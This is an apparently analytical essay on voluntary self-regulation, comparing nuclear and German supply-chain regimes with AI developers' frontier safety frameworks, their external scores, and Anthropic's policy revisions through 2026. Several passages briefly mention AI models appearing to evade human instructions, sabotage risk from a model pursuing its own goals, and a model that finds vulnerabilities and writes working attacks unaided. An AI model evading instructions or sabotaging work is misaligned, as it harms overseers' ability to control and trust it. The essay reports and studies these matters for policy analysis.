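Employees at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, slept on the job. Inspectors from the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. They returned for more inspections and wrote increasingly detailed letters to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but got no satisfactory response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down more than two years after INPO's first report. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

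Two years of peer pressure from INPO alone hadn't fixed the plant, but INPO's criticism was damaging once the plant needed permission to reopen. The oil spill commission therefore seems half right to present the episode as proof of INPO's power.

When political opposition blocked regulation of coal ash, a toxic waste, the government relied on the electric utilities' voluntary plan for managing it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also runs nuclear plants and belongs to INPO, so its peers inspected its nuclear operations closely while its handling of coal ash was mostly left alone. This is only one accident, and coal ash is less frightening than a meltdown, but a general lack of competence or goodwill can't easily explain the difference.

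In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with other recent and proposed ones, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. By 2028, plant operators will lead their own security drills while the NRC observes, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports.

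The NRC's reason for the cuts is that plants have performed well for 25 years. The cuts may do little harm if that performance is due to INPO and the plants' own efforts, but if it is partly due to NRC oversight, it may slip, perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice for some time. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objected to a similar earlier proposal, arguing that self-assessments can't replace the NRC's engineering inspections because workers' biases can affect what they choose to examine.

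### Does the secrecy help?

INPO doesn't publish its plant reports or grades. It argues that staff wouldn't speak frankly to inspectors if outsiders could read the results. If it learns a plant has broken a federal rule, it makes sure somebody tells the NRC, but the public may never hear about the plant's other weaknesses.

In 1991, GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined whether this arrangement was weakening public oversight, and found that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided against issuing a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry, so the public did not get the warning.

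The campaign group Public Citizen later obtained confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public reports on the same plants. The NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO had found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Public Citizen opposed nuclear power and accused the NRC of shielding the industry. But INPO's standards go beyond the legal minimum, which probably explains some of the gap.

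The comparison complicates the critics' case in one respect, because INPO's inspectors had evidently recorded many problems, from rusted components to unrealistic emergency drills, even though the industry pays their salaries. They might have recorded fewer if they had expected Public Citizen to read their findings.

Secrecy makes INPO's success hard to verify. American plants have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and their workers receive less radiation. But every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC also changed its methods after Three Mile Island. The evidence supports little more than the oil spill commission's conclusion that INPO "does appear to have helped".

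### Germany's deadline

In December 2016, the German government adopted a national action plan on business and human rights. It asked companies to publish a human rights policy, set up a way to identify abuses and risks in their operations and supply chains (such as forced labour at a supplier), act on what they found, report on the results and give victims a way to complain.

All of this was voluntary, but the plan set a target for at least half of the companies in Germany with more than 500 employees to have these practices in place by 2020. If they didn't, the government would consider a law. In 2018 a new coalition agreement went further and promised to legislate if voluntary action proved insufficient.

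For the decisive survey in 2020, a team led by EY approached about 2,250 of the roughly 7,000 companies in this group and received 455 valid responses. Between 13% and 17% of the companies met the standard, and another 10–12% were on the right track.

Business groups complained that the standard was too strict, but even if every company on the right track had passed, the share would have been at most 29%. The response rate was low, but for half of all the companies approached to have met the standard, about 58% of those that didn't answer would have had to meet it. That seems unlikely, because companies with good practices to describe were presumably more likely to answer.

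Nobody had measured compliance before 2016, so the threat of a law may still have raised it. But a 2019 survey had put the share at just under 20%, so there was no sign of a last-minute rush to comply as the law approached.

Parliament passed the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act in June 2021. It took effect in 2023 for companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany and in 2024 for those with at least 1,000. Many of the companies that had missed the voluntary target were therefore too small for the law to cover. The largest companies could face fines of up to 2% of their worldwide turnover.

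The law then began to weaken, so a company that had ignored the threat in 2016 would not have lost much by waiting. In 2025 another coalition agreed to replace the law with one based on a European directive. That September the cabinet approved a bill to abolish companies' reporting duty and limit fines to serious violations, and in October the enforcement agency stopped checking the reports. In December, European negotiators agreed to confine the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to delay it until 2029.

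### What Germany lacked

| Condition | Aviation reports | INPO | German action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for those who disclose | Anonymity and waived penalties | Confidential reports | None for what a company published |
| Shared exposure to one firm's accident | Considerable: a crash can put people off flying | Very strong: reputation, regulation and liability | Weak: a scandal mainly hurts the company involved |
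| Peers with leverage | Little | Chief executives and a mutual insurer | None |
| Government in reserve | A regulator that punishes individuals | A regulator that can close a plant | A possible law for everyone |

Aviation gets people to report mistakes without much peer pressure, so peer pressure can't be essential for that. It may be essential for getting a company to accept unwelcome findings about how it is run. Shared exposure isn't enough, since chemical companies had plenty of it after Bhopal, but Responsible Care still didn't reduce their pollution.

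Germany set a clear target and a deadline, measured compliance, and carried out its threat to pass a law. The threat still gave each company little reason to comply, though on paper the arrangement looks stronger than what the FAA offers pilots. About 2,500 more companies had to comply to reach the target, so one company's effort made almost no difference to whether the law would come, and a company that did everything right would get the same law as one that did nothing. Some of the keener companies, including the chocolate maker Ritter Sport, even asked for a law, which would also bind their less careful competitors.

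In aviation and nuclear power, the pilots and plants that do the work of assessing themselves also get the benefit. A pilot who files a report within 10 days may keep a licence they would have lost by staying silent. A nuclear plant with a better grade pays a lower insurance premium.

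## Scores of what frontier developers have published

The Seoul commitments offered AI developers no waived fines or cheaper insurance, yet 12 of the 20 signatories have published a frontier safety framework. Most people who have graded these frameworks think they are weak. In an assessment by the research group SaferAI, the best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%.

### Who published

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists four companies that had published a framework by September 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. The 20 signatories had until the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 to publish theirs. In March, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, the first four plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. xAI had published only a draft, dated 20 February, so at most 11 signatories had a finished framework by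 the deadline.

METR listed the same 12 companies in December 2025. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that haven't published a safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now trading as Z.ai). Mistral and Zhipu still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

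IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, bringing the total to eight, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

Uptake of 60% is far higher than in Germany, where fewer than one in five large companies met the voluntary human rights standard, or in Britain, where the algorithm register collected seven records while it was voluntary. It helps that there were only 20 signatories and that anyone could look up which of them had published. Writing the frameworks also took fairly little work. The 12 together run to just over 100 pages, which isn't much for companies of this size.

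The deadline seems to have mattered. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and since METR had found all 12 by March, those must have appeared within about three months. No other signatory seems to have published one since. The others faced very few consequences for missing the deadline. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* points out that the Paris summit's programme didn't include a follow-up on the promise.

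A company can also publish a framework that leaves out what it promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had failed to fulfil some part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

Despite the promise to stop if safeguards fall short, only nine of the 12 frameworks in METR's December comparison contain conditions for halting deployment. Only eight contain conditions for halting development, and Cohere's contains neither kind.

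Counting uptake only among signatories also leaves out companies that never signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, have neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

### Reports to the G7

Uptake is lower for a second voluntary scheme, in which companies answer questions they did not write. The G7 launched this reporting framework in February 2025 under its Hiroshima AI Process. Companies fill in a long questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, including risk assessment and incident handling, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

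The Future of Life Institute checked nine leading developers and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted substantive reports. The six that had not were Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are based in G7 countries, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are not. Five of the six G7-based companies had published a safety framework, but only three had reported.

With only six companies, the difference could easily be chance. But it's what one would expect if companies prefer a document whose contents they can choose.

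### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks).

The researchers score each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a decent one with important gaps, and 75% or more for a detailed one. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". The researchers weight the criteria by how important they think each one is.

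For example, one criterion is whether a company describes, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area of danger. It could set a limit on economic damage from cyberattacks or on deaths from biological weapons.

- Meta got 75%. It lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud on a large scale.
- xAI got 50%. It gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no limit for the risk of losing control of a model.
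- Google DeepMind got 10%. Its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", and it doesn't define those words.

Overall, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each got 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it's still a reason to be a bit careful with G42's score. The scores predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework.

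The older cases suggest that some of these gaps matter. None of the 12 companies commits not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and the Gujarat experiment showed how much an auditor's report can depend on who controls the auditor. Seven companies score 0% on involving internal auditors. All 12 score 10% or less on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet.

Companies also score low on their policies for halting development when safeguards fall short. None gets more than 50%, and eight get 25% or less. METR's count looks better because METR checks only whether a framework has such a condition, while SaferAI also grades how firm and clear it is. xAI, for instance, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

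### Is it fair to compare AI with aviation?

One could object that AI risk management is only a few years old and shouldn't be expected to match industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues largely accept this, calling their criteria aspirational and saying that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

An imaginary framework that combines the highest score any company got on each criterion would score 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple its score using only provisions that other companies have already adopted.

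| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

Youth is the best excuse for low scores in risk analysis, where even the combined best practice gets 39%. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, so it's hard to blame a company for not publishing one. Youth is a much weaker excuse in governance, because appointing an executive in charge of risk takes no new science, and banks and airlines have done it for years. Yet the median score for having such a person is 0%, and only Anthropic describes a similar role in any detail.

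A company could reach the 54% by copying the best passages from its rivals' frameworks, without changing how it tests its models. A good drafter might do this in a week. Stelling and colleagues have a similar worry, that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

But no company has done this, although the material is free and public. Perhaps companies don't care about their scores. Or perhaps they think a firm written promise would hurt them later, which would mean the wording matters more than it seems to. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. The second explanation seems more likely to me for the largest companies, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it.

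### The White House commitments

In 2023, before the Seoul summit, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examines whether the companies kept them. It usefully complements SaferAI's study because it scores the companies' actions, but its only evidence of those actions is what the companies published.

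The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws, or offers rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. A company got a point only if the researchers found a document, published by the company itself by the end of 2024, showing that it did what the indicator described.

In the published version of the study, the average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Membership may encourage good behaviour, but the members are also large companies that publish a lot, so the result could reflect the same selection bias that affected the studies of Responsible Care.

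The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The average score was 17%, or 8 of a possible 48 points across all 16 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned those 8 points among them, and the other 11 companies got none.

The 11 companies that scored zero on security may still protect their models. The study counts undisclosed action as no action, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security gets the same zero as a company with none. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting involved a promise to publish anything, and companies have more reason to keep quiet about security than about any other subject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some signatories hardly develop models, so the security commitment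 didn't suit them.

The 17% doesn't support the prediction that organisations neglect what outsiders can't see, because the scoring method gives a zero to anything outsiders can't see, whether or not the company did it.

A company could also get credit for something it had done before it promised anything, because the researchers' search covered the period from the beginning of 2023 and the first companies signed that July. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour. Economists had the same problem with the 33/50 programme, but they had emissions data from companies that didn't join, and nobody has comparable data here. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did about each one.

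### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest of the three assessments. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, and plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The institute's staff collected the evidence up to 3 June, partly with a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew about. Most are academics, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and one, Sneha Revanur, runs the campaign group Encode. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

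| Company | SaferAI score | Institute's grade for safety framework | Institute's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F (0.47) |
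| Mistral | No framework | F | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C on the index's scorecard but a C+ in its text, and 2.28 is close to the boundary.

The institute that scores the companies also campaigns on the dangers of AI, and it urged countries not to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. When it released the index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index's 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit, for now, the development of superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire.

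The outside panel limits the institute's influence over the grades, though the institute chose both the panel and the indicators. The institute's views probably affect how high the grades are overall more than how the companies rank. A panel less worried about AI might have given Anthropic a B+, but it is unlikely to have ranked Mistral first.

Seven of the eight companies in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), now have lower scores. The top three fell by at most 0.07 points, too little to mean anything, but xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47. Only Meta's score rose, from 1.10 to 1.32. The two editions aren't strictly comparable, because the panel changed slightly and the new edition adds indicators for military use and serious incidents. The panel criticised the four leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause.

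Having a framework made surprisingly little difference among the lowest-scoring companies. xAI got a D for its framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none, got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams. If the reviewers are right, a published framework without anybody clearly in charge of applying it is only slightly better than no framework.

### How much a score depends on the scorer

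Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second for their frameworks in both SaferAI's assessment and the institute's. For that part of its index, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its own panel did only the grading. The two assessments were therefore likely to agree on a lot, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the ranking than if they had been independent.

Assessments that start from different evidence disagree more. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, according to Stelling and colleagues. They attribute the difference to their narrower focus on the frameworks alone. Meta's framework describes its threat scenarios more explicitly, they say, while Google DeepMind does more safety research, which a framework score leaves out.

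The percentages mean even less outside the assessment they come from. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had earlier reviewed companies' written answers about their safety policies and given Google DeepMind 75%, before the company had published a framework. After it published one, SaferAI gave it 20%. The two reviews asked different questions and scored the answers differently, so the lower score doesn't show that Google DeepMind's standards fell.

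Scoring a developer's published documents is most reliable for identifying what they leave out. If a framework doesn't name anyone who can stop a release, an employee who wants to stop one can't appeal to the framework, however good the company's intentions are. Scores can also show whether a company's promises get weaker from one version to the next, if the scorers keep the same criteria.

These scores are much less informative about whether a promise is any good. Under SaferAI's criteria, a company gets credit for setting a danger threshold, even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. The company also gets credit for promising outside audits, even if it then picks an auditor who knows little about the subject.

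A document can't show whether a company does what the document describes. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. SaferAI may therefore underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one that writes well.

The institute's index gives one rough indication of how far companies have got. In June 2026, 16 months after the Paris deadline, it listed the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's entry comes from its own answer to the questionnaire, and Meta's uses the same wording, so this is largely the companies' own assessment.

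## Records of what frontier developers have done

In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its newest model, as its written policy required. Nine months later it removed the promise to pause from that policy. Both actions are easy to document, but it's much harder to tell whether a framework caused a company to do anything it wouldn't have done anyway.

### Models that came out before their safety reports

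Developers usually release a new model with a "system card" or "model card" that describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. Outsiders rely on these cards to see whether a company applied its framework to a particular model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that the card would follow once the model was generally available. But people could already use the experimental version, so they were already exposed to any risks it posed. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. Both positions were defensible, because the commitments include openness but set no deadline for reporting on any particular model.

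OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. That may have been fair, since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, but the company was deciding for itself whether the practice applied. In February, it had launched its Deep Research tool about three weeks before publishing that tool's system card.

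xAI was late with the framework itself. It promised to finish its February 2025 draft within three months, but it didn't publish the final version until 20 August. In July it released Grok 4, so it launched its most capable model without a finished framework to apply.

Although the report was late, Google may have finished testing Gemini before the release and been slow to write up the results. But nobody outside the company could check this at the time, or use the results to object to the release.

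### Rules that changed when they became inconvenient

Anthropic publishes a history of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 it admitted several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

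Missing the deadline by three days is trivial, and few of the organisations that auditors have examined reported their own failures so precisely. But Anthropic responded by extending the deadline to six months. It said that rushing tests makes them worse, which is plausible, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would say the same.

A more important rule changed in February 2026. Anthropic had promised to identify the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals, and explain how it had reduced them, once the model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

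Two weeks later, Anthropic adopted a new policy that replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so the public did get some of the analysis. The timing still suggests that a threshold may not hold when a model gets close to it.

### The promise to pause

The same revision, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's best-known promise. The table compares the versions, using the original documents and Williams and Freund's account in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

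| Version | Main promise | Exception for rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training if safety procedures can't keep up | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 to February 2026 | Don't train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
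| February 2026 | Maintain existing safeguards and publish goals and risk reports | Stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

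Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model (one that meets the new two-years-in-one threshold) in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. In the second situation, Anthropic would delay its model until its safeguards were at least as good as those competitors' safeguards.

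Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which may well be the most likely situation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise because of what it expected rivals to do. In the two-firm table, that expectation is enough for a firm to break its promise.

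Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests could no longer show that some models were safe, but they couldn't show that those models were dangerous either, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness. And some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND, for example, had said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

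Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic didn't correct that impression.

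Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, so those who concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything went too far. But a promise to pause is most valuable when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic's promise didn't last until then.

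Williams and Freund initially viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They argue that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for rivals, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer the third option.

They also think the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a good argument against letting a company judge whether its own models have crossed a threshold, but the new policy doesn't solve the problem, because Anthropic still sets its goals, grades its progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

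Their strongest criticism is that Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Although falling behind in a race is a reason not to promise a long pause, it is a poor reason not to promise a safety budget.

### What other companies say about rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025, the day after releasing GPT-4.1, it published a revision saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

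The clause exists because withholding a dangerous ability protects people less once it is available elsewhere. That is true, but OpenAI decides whether the rival's system is dangerous enough for the clause to apply and whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause further development or deployment, or take extra precautions, if safeguards weren't ready in time. In the February 2025 version, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards do society much less good if only one company has them.

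Meta's February 2025 framework commits the company to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it can't reduce the risk. That wording doesn't cover a model that only matches a rival's, so Meta's promise too depends on what its rivals' models can do.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who criticised all four companies for such changes, said they had undermined safety frameworks across the board.

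Each clause is reasonable by itself, but together they could let one careless developer release all the others from their promises. No company seems to have publicly invoked its clause yet, so this is still a guess.

### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about the dangers of self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly" weakened its pledges.

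According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that there were more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the February revision in a post that gave its reasons, and newspapers covered it. The statement also criticises only Anthropic, although its rivals had loosened their promises too. The statement's organisers can answer that Anthropic is the company that markets itself on safety.

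Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The offering gave investors a good opportunity to punish the company for dropping its safety promise. Anthropic might have raised even more if it had kept the promise, but the penalty can't have been very large.

### The safeguards of May 2025

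The best evidence that a framework changed what a developer did is Anthropic's decision to activate its "ASL-3" safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The safeguards included tighter protection against theft of the model and classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's framework required them once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wasn't sure that Opus 4 could do this, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule that out.

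The order of events supports the view that the framework influenced what Anthropic did. Anthropic had written the rule beforehand and published its plans for the safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it used them. No law required the safeguards at the time. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to comply with the policy.

Anthropic isn't a neutral source. Its founders worried about these dangers before they had a policy, and might have built the classifiers anyway. It also had a commercial reason to build them, since a terrorist attack planned with Claude would have been a disaster for the company. The policy probably mostly affected timing. Staff knew that the next model might have to wait if the safeguards weren't ready, which is a more persuasive argument in a meeting than a general concern about weapons.

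But even here Anthropic loosened the rule slightly. Eight days before activating the safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. The change may have corrected an unrealistic requirement, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet that requirement.

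OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and added the matching safeguards. The frameworks of at least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have therefore had some visible effect.

Cost also affects whether a developer keeps a commitment. Anthropic says it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", and it kept that commitment. It expected the next levels to be far harder, and it withdrew its commitment to them, which it thought might be ruinous.

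### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The model had discovered thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute.

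Anthropic's framework didn't require this, so it doesn't show the framework working as intended. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but version 3.0 has none for cyberattacks. Earlier versions only listed cyber operations as something to keep assessing, and Williams and Freund note that the February revision removed even those references.

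Government pressure doesn't explain the April decision well either, unless Anthropic was anticipating it. The clearest intervention came in June. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public that month, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds.

Commercial interest may have played a part. Many of the companies whose software the model could break into were Anthropic's customers or potential customers, and a public release followed by a wave of attacks would have been very expensive. Restricting access also brought impressive publicity. But Anthropic gave up about two months of revenue from general sales, and concern about the attacks was very likely a large part of the reason.

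The episode is therefore evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a valuable model voluntarily, but not that its framework made it do so. Holding back was also fairly easy for Anthropic, because it was ahead of its rivals in this field and they weren't selling an equally dangerous model while it waited. A company that held back while its rivals sold such a model would be much stronger evidence against the prediction that firms keep costly promises only while their rivals do.

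### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* voluntary steps Anthropic had taken to slow down. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

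Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Its existing products weren't affected.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is presumably small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

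Launching a model six weeks late could be a real sacrifice for a company and also a very small safety measure, because the company may lose a lot of money even if the world's AI progress barely slows down.

Amodei's essay also offers an unusual comparison between what a company will do alone and what it wants the law to require of everyone. He proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, less than a quarter of the minimum he proposed. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the period of fastest AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, so the wait would have a larger effect than the training delay.

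The framework again seems a weak explanation for the delay. It requires a delay only in the two situations described above, and Amodei's remark about how close the companies are makes it unlikely that Anthropic had clear evidence of a lasting lead. He wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for the next generation of models, which sounds like a new decision by management rather than an old rule taking effect. An April 2026 revision had clarified that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought fit, so the policy permitted the delay.

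There was plenty of outside pressure. Ortutay reports growing public concern after AI models appeared to evade human instructions, and the hostile statement was less than two weeks old. Anthropic also had an interest in influencing future laws, the main subject of the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had made the related point that Amodei's company was winning the race when his September essay called for a slower industry. A leader might like everyone to slow down. But that objection applies better to Amodei's proposals for the industry than to the delay, because a leader who slows down alone gives rivals a chance to catch up.

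### Launches that never happened

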